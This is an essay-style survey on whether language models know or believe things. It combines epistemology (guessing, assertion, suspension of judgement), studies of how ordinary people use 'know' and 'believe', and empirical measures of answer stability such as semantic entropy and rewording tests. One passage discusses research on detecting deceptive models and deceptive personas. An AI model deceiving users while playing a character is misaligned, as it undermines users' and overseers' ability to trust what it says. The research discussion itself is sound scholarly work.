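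The argument for extending claims about thinking to believing relies on ordinary speech. "I think it's raining, but I wouldn't say I believe it is" sounds incoherent, while "I think it's raining, but I wouldn't say I'm sure it is" sounds fine. Holguín finds this evidence strong but defends his theory only as an account of thinking. Clarke, in *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, replies that everyday speech also has a strong notion of belief, and disputes two linguistic tests that Hawthorne and colleagues rely on. One concerns negation. "I don't think it will rain" usually means "I think it won't", but "I'm not certain it will rain" doesn't mean "I'm certain it won't". An intermediate position is that "believe" has two related senses, much as "healthy" means different things when applied to a person and to a meal.

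I find the two-sense view the most useful here because both senses of belief describe something real. A person who thinks that Alice will win the lottery won't lend her money on that basis. Theories of knowledge need the strong, stable sense.

### Trading accuracy against informativeness

*Good Guesses* (Dorst and Mandelkern, 2021) explains why rational guesses follow these patterns. Its main example is Latif, who is choosing between four law schools. Past applicants with the same offers went to Yale 38% of the time, Harvard 30%, Stanford 20% and New York University (NYU) 12%. "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" are both natural guesses about where Latif will go. "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is a strange guess, although at 70% it is more probable than either.

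Their explanation is that guessers want to be right but also want to say something informative. They measure the informativeness of an answer by the share of possible answers it rules out. "Yale" rules out three of the four schools, so its informativeness is 0.75. A false guess has no value. The expected value of a guess p is therefore

E(p) = P(p) × J^Q(p)

where P(p) is the probability of p, Q(p) is its informativeness, and J is a number, at least 1, that stands for how much the guesser cares about being informative.

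| Guess | Probability | Informativeness | Value if J = 2 | Value if J = 5 | Value if J = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 1.27 | **2.45** |
| Yale or Harvard | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.96 | **1.52** | 2.36 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 0.88 | 0.25 | **1.05** | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| One of the four | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

"One of the four" is best only when J is below about 1.67, and "Yale" is best when J is above 10.25. "Yale or Stanford" is not best at any value of J, because "Yale or Harvard" is equally informative and more probable.

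Dorst and Mandelkern point out that the exact formula isn't needed to forbid skipping a likelier answer. Any measure does so if it ranks true guesses above false ones and otherwise depends only on how many answers a guess rules out. A post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog describes a different theory, in which the guess "red or blue" encodes a distribution that makes blue more likely than yellow.

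A model that replies "the early 1930s" when asked for a birth year is trading specificity for a better chance of being right, like a person who says "Yale or Harvard". But a reply may not show how specific an answer the model would give without outside pressure. Dorst and Mandelkern distinguish the mental state of guessing from the act of stating a guess. They imagine a threat to punch anyone who fails to name the exact number of jellybeans in a jar. The sensible response is to say a number such as "457", even with almost no idea how many there are. A test that gives credit only for an exact year applies similar but milder pressure.

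### What this does to cases B and C

If beliefs are best guesses, the difference between believing an answer and merely guessing it depends on whether someone picked it as the most likely answer or gave it without judging it the most likely. It doesn't depend on how confident they are.

The answer in case B probably fails even this weak standard. The other 19 answers fall on a dozen years, so at least one of those years came up at least twice, while 1931 came up once. If these frequencies reflected the model's credences, 1931 wouldn't be its best guess. Twenty repeats are too few to rank the years confidently, and output frequencies may not reflect credences, but nothing in the case favours 1931. The one year that the same model returns at temperature 0 could count as a belief in the weak sense, yet the model might be right to answer no if asked "Was she really born in that year?"

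In the Bond example, case C can't be excused in the same way. Each of the two questions has only two possible answers, yes and no, and yes is rational only if the year in question is at least as likely as all other years combined. This can't be true of both 1931 and 1934 unless each has a credence of exactly 0.5. So the model either has irrational beliefs or is not reporting beliefs.

### The guesser who is always right

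A guess can also be highly reliable. In *Judgment and Agency* (2015), Ernest Sosa imagines reading down the chart at an eye test. The letters shrink until he can't tell whether he is seeing an E or an F, but the technician wants an answer, so he keeps going. He thinks he is guessing, yet he gets that line right every year.

Sosa holds that the examinee's guesses are right because of a real visual ability, not luck. He credits the examinee with a low grade of what he calls animal knowledge, which requires a reliable ability but no view of one's own reliability. The examinee lacks reflective knowledge, which requires a competent assessment that the ability is good enough for that line. More confidence wouldn't be enough, since confidence can be unfounded.

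One objection is that a person who resorts to guessing already doubts whether they can do the task, and that this doubt, however misplaced, prevents even animal knowledge. On Sosa's account, a guesser aims only to be right, whereas a person who judges also aims to be right through competence. *A Simpler Model of Judgment* argues that the distinction between judging and guessing doesn't require this additional aim.

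The eye test shows that a guess can be right through ability rather than luck. The examinee is unsure but reliable, unlike the model in case D, which gives its answer steadily but is right by accident. Suppose a model labels a thousand birth years "only a guess" and 950 of them are correct. The label might be accurate about the model's lack of a settled belief, but it would be a poor guide to whether the years came from a reliable source. Whether ordinary people would say that such an examinee knows the answer is a separate question, which psychologists have tested with Colin Radford's story of an unconfident examinee.

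### Accepting, asserting and suspending judgement

People also act on propositions they don't believe. L. Jonathan Cohen, in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), described belief as a disposition to feel that something is true and acceptance as a policy of using it as a premise. A defence lawyer can accept throughout a trial that a client is innocent while believing the client is guilty. Cohen considered acceptance voluntary and belief involuntary.

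If a user tells a model to assume that the botanist was born in 1934 and asks how old she turned in 1960, the model will reply "26". It has used the birth year as a premise, but this is no evidence that it believes she was born then. On Cohen's definition, a system without feelings could accept propositions but never believe them. Few of the other accounts make feeling essential, so this conclusion depends heavily on his definition.

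A speaker who asserts a claim takes on a commitment to defend it or withdraw it if challenged. Philosophers disagree about what a speaker needs before taking this on:

- On the knowledge norm, which Timothy Williamson defends, one should assert only what one knows.
- On the belief norm, one should assert only what one believes.

If the models have beliefs in cases A and D, an unhedged answer of "1931" satisfies the belief norm in both. It also satisfies the knowledge norm in case A, on theories that count that case as knowledge. It doesn't satisfy the knowledge norm in case D if luck rules out knowledge there. In case B it breaks both norms, if it is an assertion at all. "My best guess is 1931" breaks neither norm, because it doesn't present the year as known or believed.

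Jennifer Lackey rejects both norms. In her best-known example, a teacher with creationist beliefs recognises that the evidence supports evolution and teaches it to her pupils. Lackey thinks the teacher's assertions are proper even though she doesn't believe them, because it would be reasonable to believe them. Under a similar norm, well-supported answers from a model that believes nothing could also be proper.

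*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested how 12 models understand the link between asserting and believing. It used sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", which could be true but sounds absurd as an assertion. The philosopher G. E. Moore drew attention to this oddity, which disappears if the speaker is only reading the first part aloud from a worksheet. Moving the sentence into a reading exercise raised the share of models' replies that accepted it by 53 percentage points with reasoning switched on and by 40 without. The same change raised acceptance of an ordinary sentence by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without.

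When asked what a speaker could say in various situations, the models followed the belief norm, even when the speaker's evidence pointed the other way. But their judgements as listeners didn't match these answers, and they often named Moore's paradox in their reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences. The experiment concerns a fictional speaker, Robin, so it doesn't show which norm, if any, governs the models' own answers. Philosophers still disagree about whether a model can assert anything.

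Declining to answer raises a similar problem. Sosa (2015), in *Knowledge, Reflection, and Action*, argues that suspending judgement is an intention neither to affirm nor to deny. This intention can be unconscious, like a driver's intention to brake at a red light. He rejects the view that suspending is just considering a question while neither believing nor disbelieving, because someone who is still making up their mind does that too, and a person can go on suspending judgement after they stop thinking about the question. Jane Friedman also treats suspension as more than an absence of belief, but she considers it an attitude to the question itself, as wondering and curiosity are.

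Sosa and Friedman differ on what it takes for a model that says "I don't know" to be suspending judgment. For Sosa, the model would need an intention about its own affirmations, and to suspend properly it would also have to respond to the risk of being wrong. Friedman requires only that the model treat the question as open. A model that declines every question about private individuals because its developer trained it to do so need not meet either condition.

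### Whether language models believe anything

Murray Shanahan gives an influential sceptical argument in *Talking about Large Language Models*. If someone asks who first walked on the Moon and a model replies "Neil Armstrong", Shanahan says the model has really answered the question of which words are likely to follow in human text. He argues that belief in the full sense requires the ability to tell truth from falsehood by checking against the world, which a model can't do on its own. He is less strict about larger systems that include a model and can look things up or act.

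Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) reach a more sweeping conclusion in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They describe text generation as a random walk through a network of possible tokens, in which true and false continuations come from the same distribution and nothing in the procedure is directed at truth. If a model repeatedly gives the same answer, that shows only that probability is concentrated on that answer. "Mode persistence is not belief", they write, so on this view even the model in case A believes nothing. They also argue that adding search or other tools makes the system more convincing but not more knowledgeable.

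The description of sampling is accurate, but it doesn't settle whether models have beliefs. Any beliefs a model has would have to affect its output through the probabilities, just as a person's beliefs affect speech through nerve signals. Researchers can test the claim that nothing inside the model separates true continuations from false ones, because it is a claim about what the network computes. The argument also fits the first stage of training better than the second, in which developers often reward answers for being correct. The sceptical case is strongest on contact with the world, because a model without tools can't find out that the botanist's parish register gives another year.

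Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the opposite view in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They object to arguments that begin with how a model works and conclude that it is "just" a predictor. They begin with what models visibly do, such as answering questions and making plans, and then argue from the links between mental states that something that answers questions knows things, and something that knows things believes them. A sceptic can reject the argument's first step by denying that the model answers questions in the relevant sense, as Shanahan does in his Moon example.

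Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue more cautiously in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). They ask separately whether models have internal representations of the world and whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires involve. They find good support for representations on several leading theories, but regard the evidence about dispositions as less conclusive.

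The most common empirical objection to the view that language models have beliefs is that they behave inconsistently. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* replies that people also react to framing and violate the axioms of probability, yet we don't conclude that they have no beliefs. The useful test is whether an inferred belief predicts behaviour despite this inconsistency, and for the most capable models in the paper's experiments, it did. On an interpretationist account, this is evidence that those models have beliefs. A representationalist would also want evidence about their internal states.

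Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions that an internal representation should meet before researchers call it belief-like:

- Accuracy: it should generally match the truth on subjects the model can be expected to know about.
- Coherence: it should respect logic and probability. The values for "born in 1931" and "not born in 1931" should add up to 1, for example.
- Uniformity: the same kind of representation should mark truth in different fields, such as botany, arithmetic and film.
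- Use: the model should rely on it, so that changing the representation changes what the model says or does.

Freedman and Toni cite these conditions as a reason not to rest a claim about belief on one verbal report. Meeting all four is hard, because a probe might find an accurate pattern that the model never uses. But they do not guarantee knowledge. Accuracy applies to a whole body of answers, so the model in case D could meet all four and still be right about the botanist by luck. A model in case B that coherently gave 1931 a value of 0.05 could also meet them, and it would then have a credence about the year without believing that it was 1931.

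### Whose belief it is

Even if a chatbot contains beliefs, they may not belong to "the model". The same weights serve many conversations at once, each with its own text. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* lists three candidates for the believer: the model itself, a single running conversation, and something in between, such as a persona the model takes on.

This matters most for case C, where the two answers come from separate conversations. If each conversation is a separate believer, the two disagree, but neither has contradicted itself. Asking both questions in one conversation doesn't solve the problem, because the first answer becomes part of the input for the second. A researcher can instead copy a conversation at some point and ask each copy a different question. The same study used this method on models that had begun to reason about a problem, comparing the beliefs of copies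 with the same initial reasoning. It found that beliefs changed meaningfully as the reasoning went on, so a conversation can have a belief that the underlying model doesn't.

Sometimes an answer reflects no belief at all. Shanahan and two co-authors describe a game in which a chatbot says it has thought of an object and the user tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. If the user asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, because it had never settled on one. A model that wrote an object into its chain of thought at the start would avoid this, because every later reply would depend on the same text.

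Personas also make it harder to tell what a model believes. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out that models readily play characters, and that it is often unclear whether a model playing a deceptive character intends to deceive anyone. They also show that some prompts appear to change what a model believes. A false statement after such a prompt might be sincere, even if it contradicts what the model said elsewhere. If a user asks a model to speak as a Victorian astronomer and the model says that the Milky Way is the whole universe, the statement fits the character's beliefs and shows little about what the model would say in its own voice.

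### Whether every answer is a guess

In the Astral Codex Ten post *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that when models state falsehoods, they are guessing, like pupils in an exam. A pupil who doesn't know who negotiated the purchase of southern Arizona could write "John Smith". The chance of being right might be one in 10,000, but a blank answer has no chance. Most pupils would be too embarrassed to do this. Alexander argues that models lack this shame because their training rewards correct guesses and doesn't punish wrong ones. He adds that even a fully trained model is guessing.

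The account fits case B well, but it misdescribes the first stage of training, when the model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens instead of picking one answer. Its penalty for each token is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a text continues with "heads" 60% of the time and "tails" 40%. A model that gives "heads" a probability of 0.6 has an average penalty of 0.67. A model that gives it 0.99 has an average penalty of 1.85, because its penalty is large whenever "tails" comes up. This stage therefore penalizes overconfident guessing. The exam comparison better describes later training and tests that give points for correct answers and nothing for "I don't know".

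Learning by prediction doesn't make every later answer a guess either. A child who learns capitals from flashcards guesses at first, and the corrections gradually turn the guesses into knowledge. Filling in the missing surname in Alexander's example, "my friend Mr. ___", is a guess because nothing in the sentence or the training data establishes the name, whereas reliable texts do establish the botanist's birth year in case A. In the strong sense of belief, whether an answer is a guess depends on whether the model has a settled view when it answers, and we can't tell that from how it was trained.

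Some errors are not guesses either. If the article in case D had been wrong about the botanist as well as her namesake, the model would have given the false year just as steadily, however the question was worded. That would look much more like a false belief, and calling it a guess would hide that the error came from a bad source.

The essay says that a model which writes "John Smith" is giving "its real best guess". If Holguín is right that thinking is believing in the weak sense, a model that picked John Smith as the likeliest name would believe that he negotiated the purchase, even though the chance that he did is only one in 10,000. Showing that a model guesses would then also show that it has beliefs.

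Alexander also holds that a model knows when it is making something up, because researchers see features related to deception become active inside it. This is the part of his case that could distinguish a guess from a sincere mistake, but it depends on interpreting those features correctly. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack the confidently labelled examples of honest and deceptive behaviour needed to check such an interpretation.

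## Surveys of what people count as knowing and believing

Most theories of knowledge assume that anyone who knows something also believes it, a claim philosophers call the entailment thesis. In 1966 Colin Radford published an example meant to refute the thesis, and researchers have since tried versions of the example on people with no training in philosophy.

### Radford's examinee

Radford's character Jean is sure he knows no English history. When someone asks him for dates, such as the year Elizabeth I died, he feels he is guessing, but he gets many right. This surprises him, and he concludes he knew some English history after all.

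Radford held that Jean knew the date without believing it. Jean didn't believe it because he had no confidence in "1603" and took it for a guess, but he had once learned the date and still remembered it. Rose and Schaffer (2013), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, quote Radford's later slogan, "He remembers, so he knows". By remembering, Radford meant being able to give the right answer because of having learned it, not by a fluke.

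Some philosophers accept that Jean knows the date but say that he believes it too. L. Jonathan Cohen argued that Jean seems to lack the belief only if we look at his behavior in the moment rather than over a longer period. David Armstrong suggested that Jean might have two conflicting beliefs, one that Elizabeth died in 1603 and one that she didn't, and that people notice only the second. Keith Lehrer and others concluded instead that Jean doesn't believe the date and therefore doesn't know it.

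Armstrong also thought the example was too unclear to test a theory with, and this became the usual response. Radford replied in 1988 that the example might be perfectly clear, and that philosophers missed this because they had learned the traditional analysis from a narrow range of examples. If so, people who had never studied the analysis should be more willing than philosophers to say that Jean knows without believing.

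### Five stories for passers-by

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, tested this prediction on the University of Wisconsin at Madison campus. They offered passers-by a candy bar for filling in a questionnaire with one story and one yes-or-no question.

In their version of Radford's example, Kate has gone over the date of Elizabeth's death many times and recited it to a friend a few hours before her exam. As she reaches the question, the teacher announces that one minute is left. Kate panics, can't recall the date, tells herself she will have to guess, and writes "1603". Thirty people said whether Kate knew that Elizabeth died in 1603, and another thirty said whether she believed it. The other four stories also had thirty respondents per question.

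| Story | Said the character knows | Said the character believes |
|---|---|---|
| Kate writes the right date but feels she is guessing | 87% | 37% |
| Ben has read that a bridge is closed but absent-mindedly drives towards it | 67% | 50% |
| Juliet has good evidence that athletes are equally capable students but treats them as less intelligent | 63% | 23% |
| Jamie has just seen a film about aliens in taps and screams when a friend turns one on | 83% | 30% |
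| Tim has ample evidence of his wife's affair but insists she is faithful | 87% | 67% |

The differences for Kate, Juliet and Jamie were statistically significant. Those for Ben and Tim were not.

People might avoid saying that Kate "believes" the date because that would suggest she doesn't know it. To check this, the researchers gave another group a version in which Kate writes a wrong date, "1613". Nobody can know a false date, so this reason for avoiding "believes" no longer applied, but only 27% said that she believed it.

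When asked whether Kate *thinks* that Elizabeth died in 1603, 77% of people said yes, but only 37% said that she *believes* it. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suspect that some people took "think" to mean "guess" or "suspect". This fits Holguín's theory that to think something is to guess it, but the lower figure for "believes" counts against extending the theory to belief. The evidence is limited, because Mark Phelan got 50% when he repeated the "think" question, and people gave similar answers for both words in three of the other stories.

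The researchers also asked 40 people directly whether someone can know that something is true without believing it, and 21 said yes. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel conclude only that Radford's view does not plainly conflict with ordinary judgement, and that philosophers who hold the entailment thesis therefore need to argue for it.

Their own explanation comes from Gilbert Ryle, who called "know" a capacity verb and "believe" a tendency verb. A person can have the capacity to juggle six balls and still drop them on most attempts. Similarly, Kate has the capacity to produce the date, but while she panics she has no steady tendency to rely on it. On this account, a model could know a year that it gives in only one reply out of twenty, as long as that reply draws on something it learned from a reliable text. Nothing suggests that this happened in case B.

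### Whether Kate believes the date after all

Rose and Schaffer reply that "believe" has two senses. In the occurrent sense, a person believes only what they are consciously endorsing. In the dispositional sense, they believe whatever information is available for them to endorse, so someone who is asleep still believes that 7 + 5 = 12. Only the dispositional sense matters for knowledge, because otherwise people would know almost nothing while asleep. Rose and Schaffer hold that Kate has the dispositional belief throughout, and that her panic masks it, much as packing stops a fragile glass from breaking when something hits it.

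They first repeated the original experiment but asked each person both questions. Just over half said that Kate knew the date and didn't believe it, so the earlier result did not depend on comparing two groups of people. Rose and Schaffer then tried three ways of bringing out the dispositional sense:

- They asked whether Kate still believed the date, and explained that this meant having the information stored in her mind, whether or not she could retrieve it. 61% now said that she both knew and believed it.
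- They added a character called Dave, who had studied as hard as Kate but was sleeping through the exam, and asked about his beliefs before asking about hers. 83% said that Dave believed the date, and 47% said that Kate both knew and believed it.
- They asked whether Kate was "disposed to believe" the date. 55% said that she both knew it and had this disposition.

About a fifth of respondents still said that Kate knew the date without believing it.

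The 61% is weak evidence for the entailment thesis. The question defined belief as still holding the information, which is close to what Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel mean by the capacity involved in knowing. Respondents may have accepted that definition only to answer the question, a worry that Joshua Knobe raised with Rose and Schaffer. The version with Dave is a better test because it uses the ordinary word "believe" without defining it, but fewer than half the respondents gave the answer that Rose and Schaffer predicted. Both sides agree that Kate retained the date and that panic kept her from relying on it, but they disagree about whether to call that belief.

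Murray, Sytsma and Livengood (2013), in *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)*, looked for examples in which nothing blocks the character's access to the information. Their characters included a cash register, a border collie that barks the answers to sums, God, and Karen, a physics student whose parents taught her that the earth is the centre of the universe. Karen still holds this view, but in her exam she marks "The earth revolves around the sun" as true. Murray and colleagues propose that belief, unlike knowledge, requires mental assent.

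According to *Belief through Thick and Thin* (Buckwalter, Rose and Turri 2015), 46% of the people in that study said that Karen knows the earth revolves around the sun but doesn't believe it, and 28% said that the dog knows but doesn't believe that 2 + 2 = 4. Buckwalter and colleagues explain such answers by distinguishing thin belief, which is merely representing something as true, from thick belief, which also involves endorsing it, for example by feeling, speaking or acting accordingly. They claim that knowledge requires only thin belief.

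They tested this on 329 people. Only 11% of those who read the original story said that Karen believed the earth revolves around the sun. When the story added that she told her friends she couldn't deny the evidence, 61% said so. A third group read the original story but was asked whether Karen thinks this "at least on some level", and 66% said yes. In that group, 12% said she knew it but denied that she believed it, compared with 37% for the original wording.

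However, the phrase "at least on some level" may make people readier to ascribe any mental state, not only a particular kind of belief. In a follow-up with 64 people, the researchers added it to the question about knowledge as well, and 80% said that Karen knew. Without the phrase, 47% had said so about the same story.

### Confidence and luck

Kate's story suggests that people don't require confidence for knowledge, but a much larger experiment suggests that they do. In *Justified True Belief revisited*, Fischer, Erhardt and colleagues asked 1,295 Americans whether a man called Steve knew certain claims about climate change and astrophysics. The researchers independently varied whether the claim was true, how good Steve's evidence was, and whether he was confident or uncertain.

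Making Steve uncertain lowered the share of people who said he knew by about 42 percentage points. Making the claim true instead of false raised that share by about 18 points, and changing his evidence shifted it by at most 5 points. More than half of the participants said Steve knew a false claim when he was confident, but only about a quarter said he knew a true, well-supported claim when he was uncertain.

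People may have judged Kate differently because her story describes her learning the date and then producing it. Steve only hears that a claim has support and remains unsure about it, which might look like failing to take the information in. If people judge chatbots as they judge Steve, a confident tone will do more than good evidence to persuade them that a model knows. This is an extrapolation, though, because the experiment was about a person.

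Researchers have also tested whether people deny that someone who is right by luck, as the model is in case D, has knowledge. Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Registered Replication Report*, presented three stories to 4,724 people in 19 regions. In one of them, Darrel correctly identifies an animal that happens to be the only one of its species among many lookalikes. An earlier, smaller study had found no significant difference between responses to this story and to one without the lookalikes. Hall and colleagues found that people were less likely to say the character knew when luck was involved, but the effect was small. About 43% of participants denied knowledge even in the versions where luck played no part.

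### What philosophers and computer scientists say about models

Fierro and colleagues surveyed experts about language models, recruiting 105 volunteers through mailing lists and personal contacts. About half (roughly 53) called themselves philosophers and 36% (roughly 38) computer scientists. They rated informal versions of the five definitions of knowledge on a scale from 1 (disagree completely) to 5 (agree completely). In the table, ratings of 4 or 5 count as agreement and ratings of 1 or 2 as disagreement.

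| Knowledge is … | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| true belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| a basic notion that nothing else defines | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| belief that comes from intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| belief that leads to correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

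The wording may have affected some of these ratings. The version of "true belief" left out the requirement that a believer also accept everything that follows from the belief. Fierro and colleagues also suspect that the word "useful" in the statement about predictions led some people to think all knowledge had to be useful for some goal.

Only 11% of the philosophers said that language models know things now, and 54% said that they don't. The computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 34% saying yes and 31% no. Both groups were more likely to say that models could know things in theory. Among philosophers, 24% said yes and 33% no, and the other 43% were undecided or found the question unclear. Among computer scientists, 55% said yes and 21% no. Only 22% of philosophers and 7% of computer scientists ruled out knowledge in everything that isn't human, though some of the others may have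 been thinking of animals.

The samples are small and self-selected. About six philosophers said that models already know things, and they were judging models from 2024 or earlier. The percentages are therefore a poor estimate of opinion in either profession today.

Fierro and colleagues suggest that the groups disagree about models because they favour slightly different definitions of knowledge. This can only be part of the explanation, because justified true belief and intellectual virtue were the most popular definitions in both groups. Two people can accept the same definition and still disagree about whether a model meets it. For instance, someone who thinks knowledge comes from intellectual virtue might doubt that a model aims at the truth.

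### From usage to a particular answer

Surveys like these are good evidence of how people use the words "know" and "believe", but even then the results can depend on how the question is asked. *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions* (2025) tested 17 populations in 11 countries to see whether people require more evidence for knowledge when a mistake would have serious consequences. They did when asked how much evidence a character would need to collect, but not when the story fixed how much evidence the character had. The study concludes that people's beliefs about when to say someone knows something differ from when they actually say it.

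More importantly, the stories include facts that are usually missing when a model answers a question. The passers-by in Madison didn't have to work out whether Kate had learned the date, because the story stated it. Even if every respondent had agreed that she knew it, their agreement wouldn't show whether a particular model's "1931" came from a reliable text or a lucky draw.

Suppose the model in case A replies, "I'm only guessing, but 1931." This is the closest parallel to Kate, because the model has a reliable source for the year but describes its answer as a guess. Radford's argument implies that the model knows the year, whether or not it believes the answer. Rose and Schaffer's argument implies that it also has a dispositional belief. On Lehrer's view, the model doesn't know the year unless it believes the answer. All three verdicts assume that a model can have states such as knowledge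 and belief.

The model in case B could add the same words, but it would not be like Kate, since nothing it had learned led it to 1931. The disclaimer therefore doesn't show whether a model's answer came from something it had learned. It may not even express a lack of confidence. Readers trust Kate's remark because they know about her panic, whereas a model may have picked up the phrase in training as a polite way to answer questions about obscure people.

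Rose and Schaffer imagine that Kate will calm down and recall the date later the same day. A researcher can run a similar test on a model by asking about the botanist in new conversations and giving it tasks that depend on her birth year. If the model keeps answering 1931 and uses that year to work out her age, it probably has a dispositional belief despite its disclaimer. If it gives different years, its original answer was a guess.

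A steady answer would still not settle case D. If Kate had memorised 1603 from a page that wrongly gave it as a different queen's date, she would write the same answer in the same panic and recall it just as easily afterwards.

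## Experiments that repeat and reword the question

A stable belief should show up in more than one answer, so researchers ask a model about the same fact many times and measure whether the answer survives. For the botanist, the tests could look like this:

- Repeat the question: ask "What year was she born?" in 20 separate conversations.
- Reword it: ask "What is her year of birth?" or "When was she born?"
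- Ask what follows from the answer: how old she turned in 1960, or whether she was born in 1934.
- Push back: reply "Are you sure? I thought it was 1928."

Researchers can measure stability without an answer key, because they only compare the model's answers with one another. They need the key to check whether stable answers are more often correct. *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) tested 16 models on 4,411 facts and mathematical problems, using 76,766 queries. Correct answers varied widely in how stable the knowledge behind them seemed to be. Within a given model, higher stability usually went with higher accuracy on ways of asking the question that hadn't been used to measure stability.

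### Semantic entropy

If we count distinct texts, "Paris" and "It's Paris" are two answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) introduced what became a standard way to avoid this problem in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They wanted to detect confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant factor such as the random seed can change them.

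Their method samples ten answers to a question x. A second model then checks which answers entail each other in both directions, and those answers form a cluster c. The probability of a cluster, P(c | x), is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in it. Semantic entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over the clusters:

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x)

If a developer doesn't release token probabilities, researchers can use the share of samples in each cluster instead. Calculated this way, with natural logarithms, the entropy of the 20 answers in case A is 0.20. In case B, if seven of the dozen other years come up twice and five come up once, the entropy is 2.51, out of a maximum of 3.00 for 20 answers.

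Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of datasets and models, with models as large as Llama 2 70B. A randomly chosen correct answer had lower entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one about 79% of the time, compared with 69% without the grouping by meaning. The grouping can go wrong. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others, the method treated these as different answers and flagged a confabulation.

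*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a later paper on the same problem, describes incompatible answers to one question as a sign that the model has no stable underlying belief. This is a reasonable interpretation of case B. But low entropy doesn't show that the model has a belief. If the model in case C always says yes when asked about 1931 and always says yes when asked about 1934, its answers to each question have zero entropy.

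### How much a correct sample shows

Suppose a model has stable answers to half the questions in a test and guesses the rest. Each sample has a 0.95 chance of being right if the answer is stable and a 0.10 chance if it is a guess. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the model has a stable answer, given one correct sample, is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.90

Three correct samples in a row have a probability of 0.95³ = 0.857 if the answer is stable and 0.10³ = 0.001 if it is a guess. Seeing all three raises the probability that the answer is stable to 0.999. This result also depends on the share of questions to which the model has stable answers. If that share were only one in ten, a single correct sample would give a 0.51 probability that the answer is stable, though three would still give 0.99.

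The calculation assumes that the model guesses afresh each time, but it might have a favourite guess. A model that has never read about the botanist could say 1931 in nearly every conversation because that year seems typical for someone of her profession. *Forty Questions* (2026) shows how regular models' preferences can be. Its method correctly identified the model behind a set of forty one-word answers 92% of the time. Simply counting matches with each model's favourite answers worked 76% of the time. The study doesn't measure how often models repeat a factual guess.

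The table shows how repeating a guess affects the calculation. In the last two columns, the model is still right on 10% of the questions it guesses, but for some or all of those questions it gives the same guess in every sample.

| Correct samples in a row | Every guess is a new draw | Model repeats its guess on a fifth of guessed questions | Model repeats its guess on all guessed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
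| 1 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| 2 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.896 |
| 10 | over 0.999 | 0.968 | 0.857 |

If the model always repeats its guesses, extra samples slightly lower the probability, because a stable answer in this example fails one time in twenty and a repeated guess never varies. Even if the model repeats itself on only a fifth of the guessed questions, the probability never rises above 0.976, however many correct samples are drawn.

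The samples are dependent because they all share one model and one prompt. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* therefore counts scenarios, not responses, as independent evidence. Twenty answers about the botanist give a good estimate of how the model answers that one question, but estimating how often the model repeats a guess requires many questions, preferably including some about people who don't exist.

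### Any wording and every wording

A model that gives the same guess each time a question is repeated might change it when the question is reworded. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on reworded questions from four benchmarks. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the new versions, and the researchers discarded any that shared too many words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks for a change of meaning. Human reviewers of about 1,250 pairs of original and reworded questions agreed with the checks 92% to 98% of the time. The models answered without random sampling, so that differences between their answers would come from the wording.

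These are the results for four models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions:

| Model | Correct on the original wording | Correct on at least one wording | Correct on every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 49.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 31.0% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.7% | 22.5% | 8.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.1% | 14.8% | 2.1% |

Rewording changed which questions the models answered correctly, but average accuracy doesn't show most of that change. GPT-4.1 scored 37.4% across all wordings, almost the same as on the original questions, because it gained nearly as many correct answers as it lost. In some cases, a model that lost a correct answer had declined to answer rather than made an error. GPT-4o declined to answer 56% of the original questions and 64% of the reworded ones, so a new wording sometimes changed whether it answered.

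Faghih and colleagues argue that a correct answer to even one wording of a question is strong evidence that the model has the information somewhere. A model asked for the capital of France could name thousands of cities, so it would be unlikely to name Paris by chance. But models don't guess evenly among all possible answers. If a guess has a 0.10 chance of being right and nine wordings produce nine independent guesses, at least one will be right 61% of the time. Requiring a correct answer to every wording is too strict, because a model with an independent 0.95 chance on each of nine wordings would get all nine right only 63% of the time.

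Taking the best of several samples creates the same problem. *MSQA* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of questions about different cultures, sampled up to 32 answers to each question. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose substantially when one correct sample was enough, but its best and worst samples differed widely. The paper concludes that occasional correct answers are not stable knowledge, and notes that users, who see one sample, can't tell the two apart.

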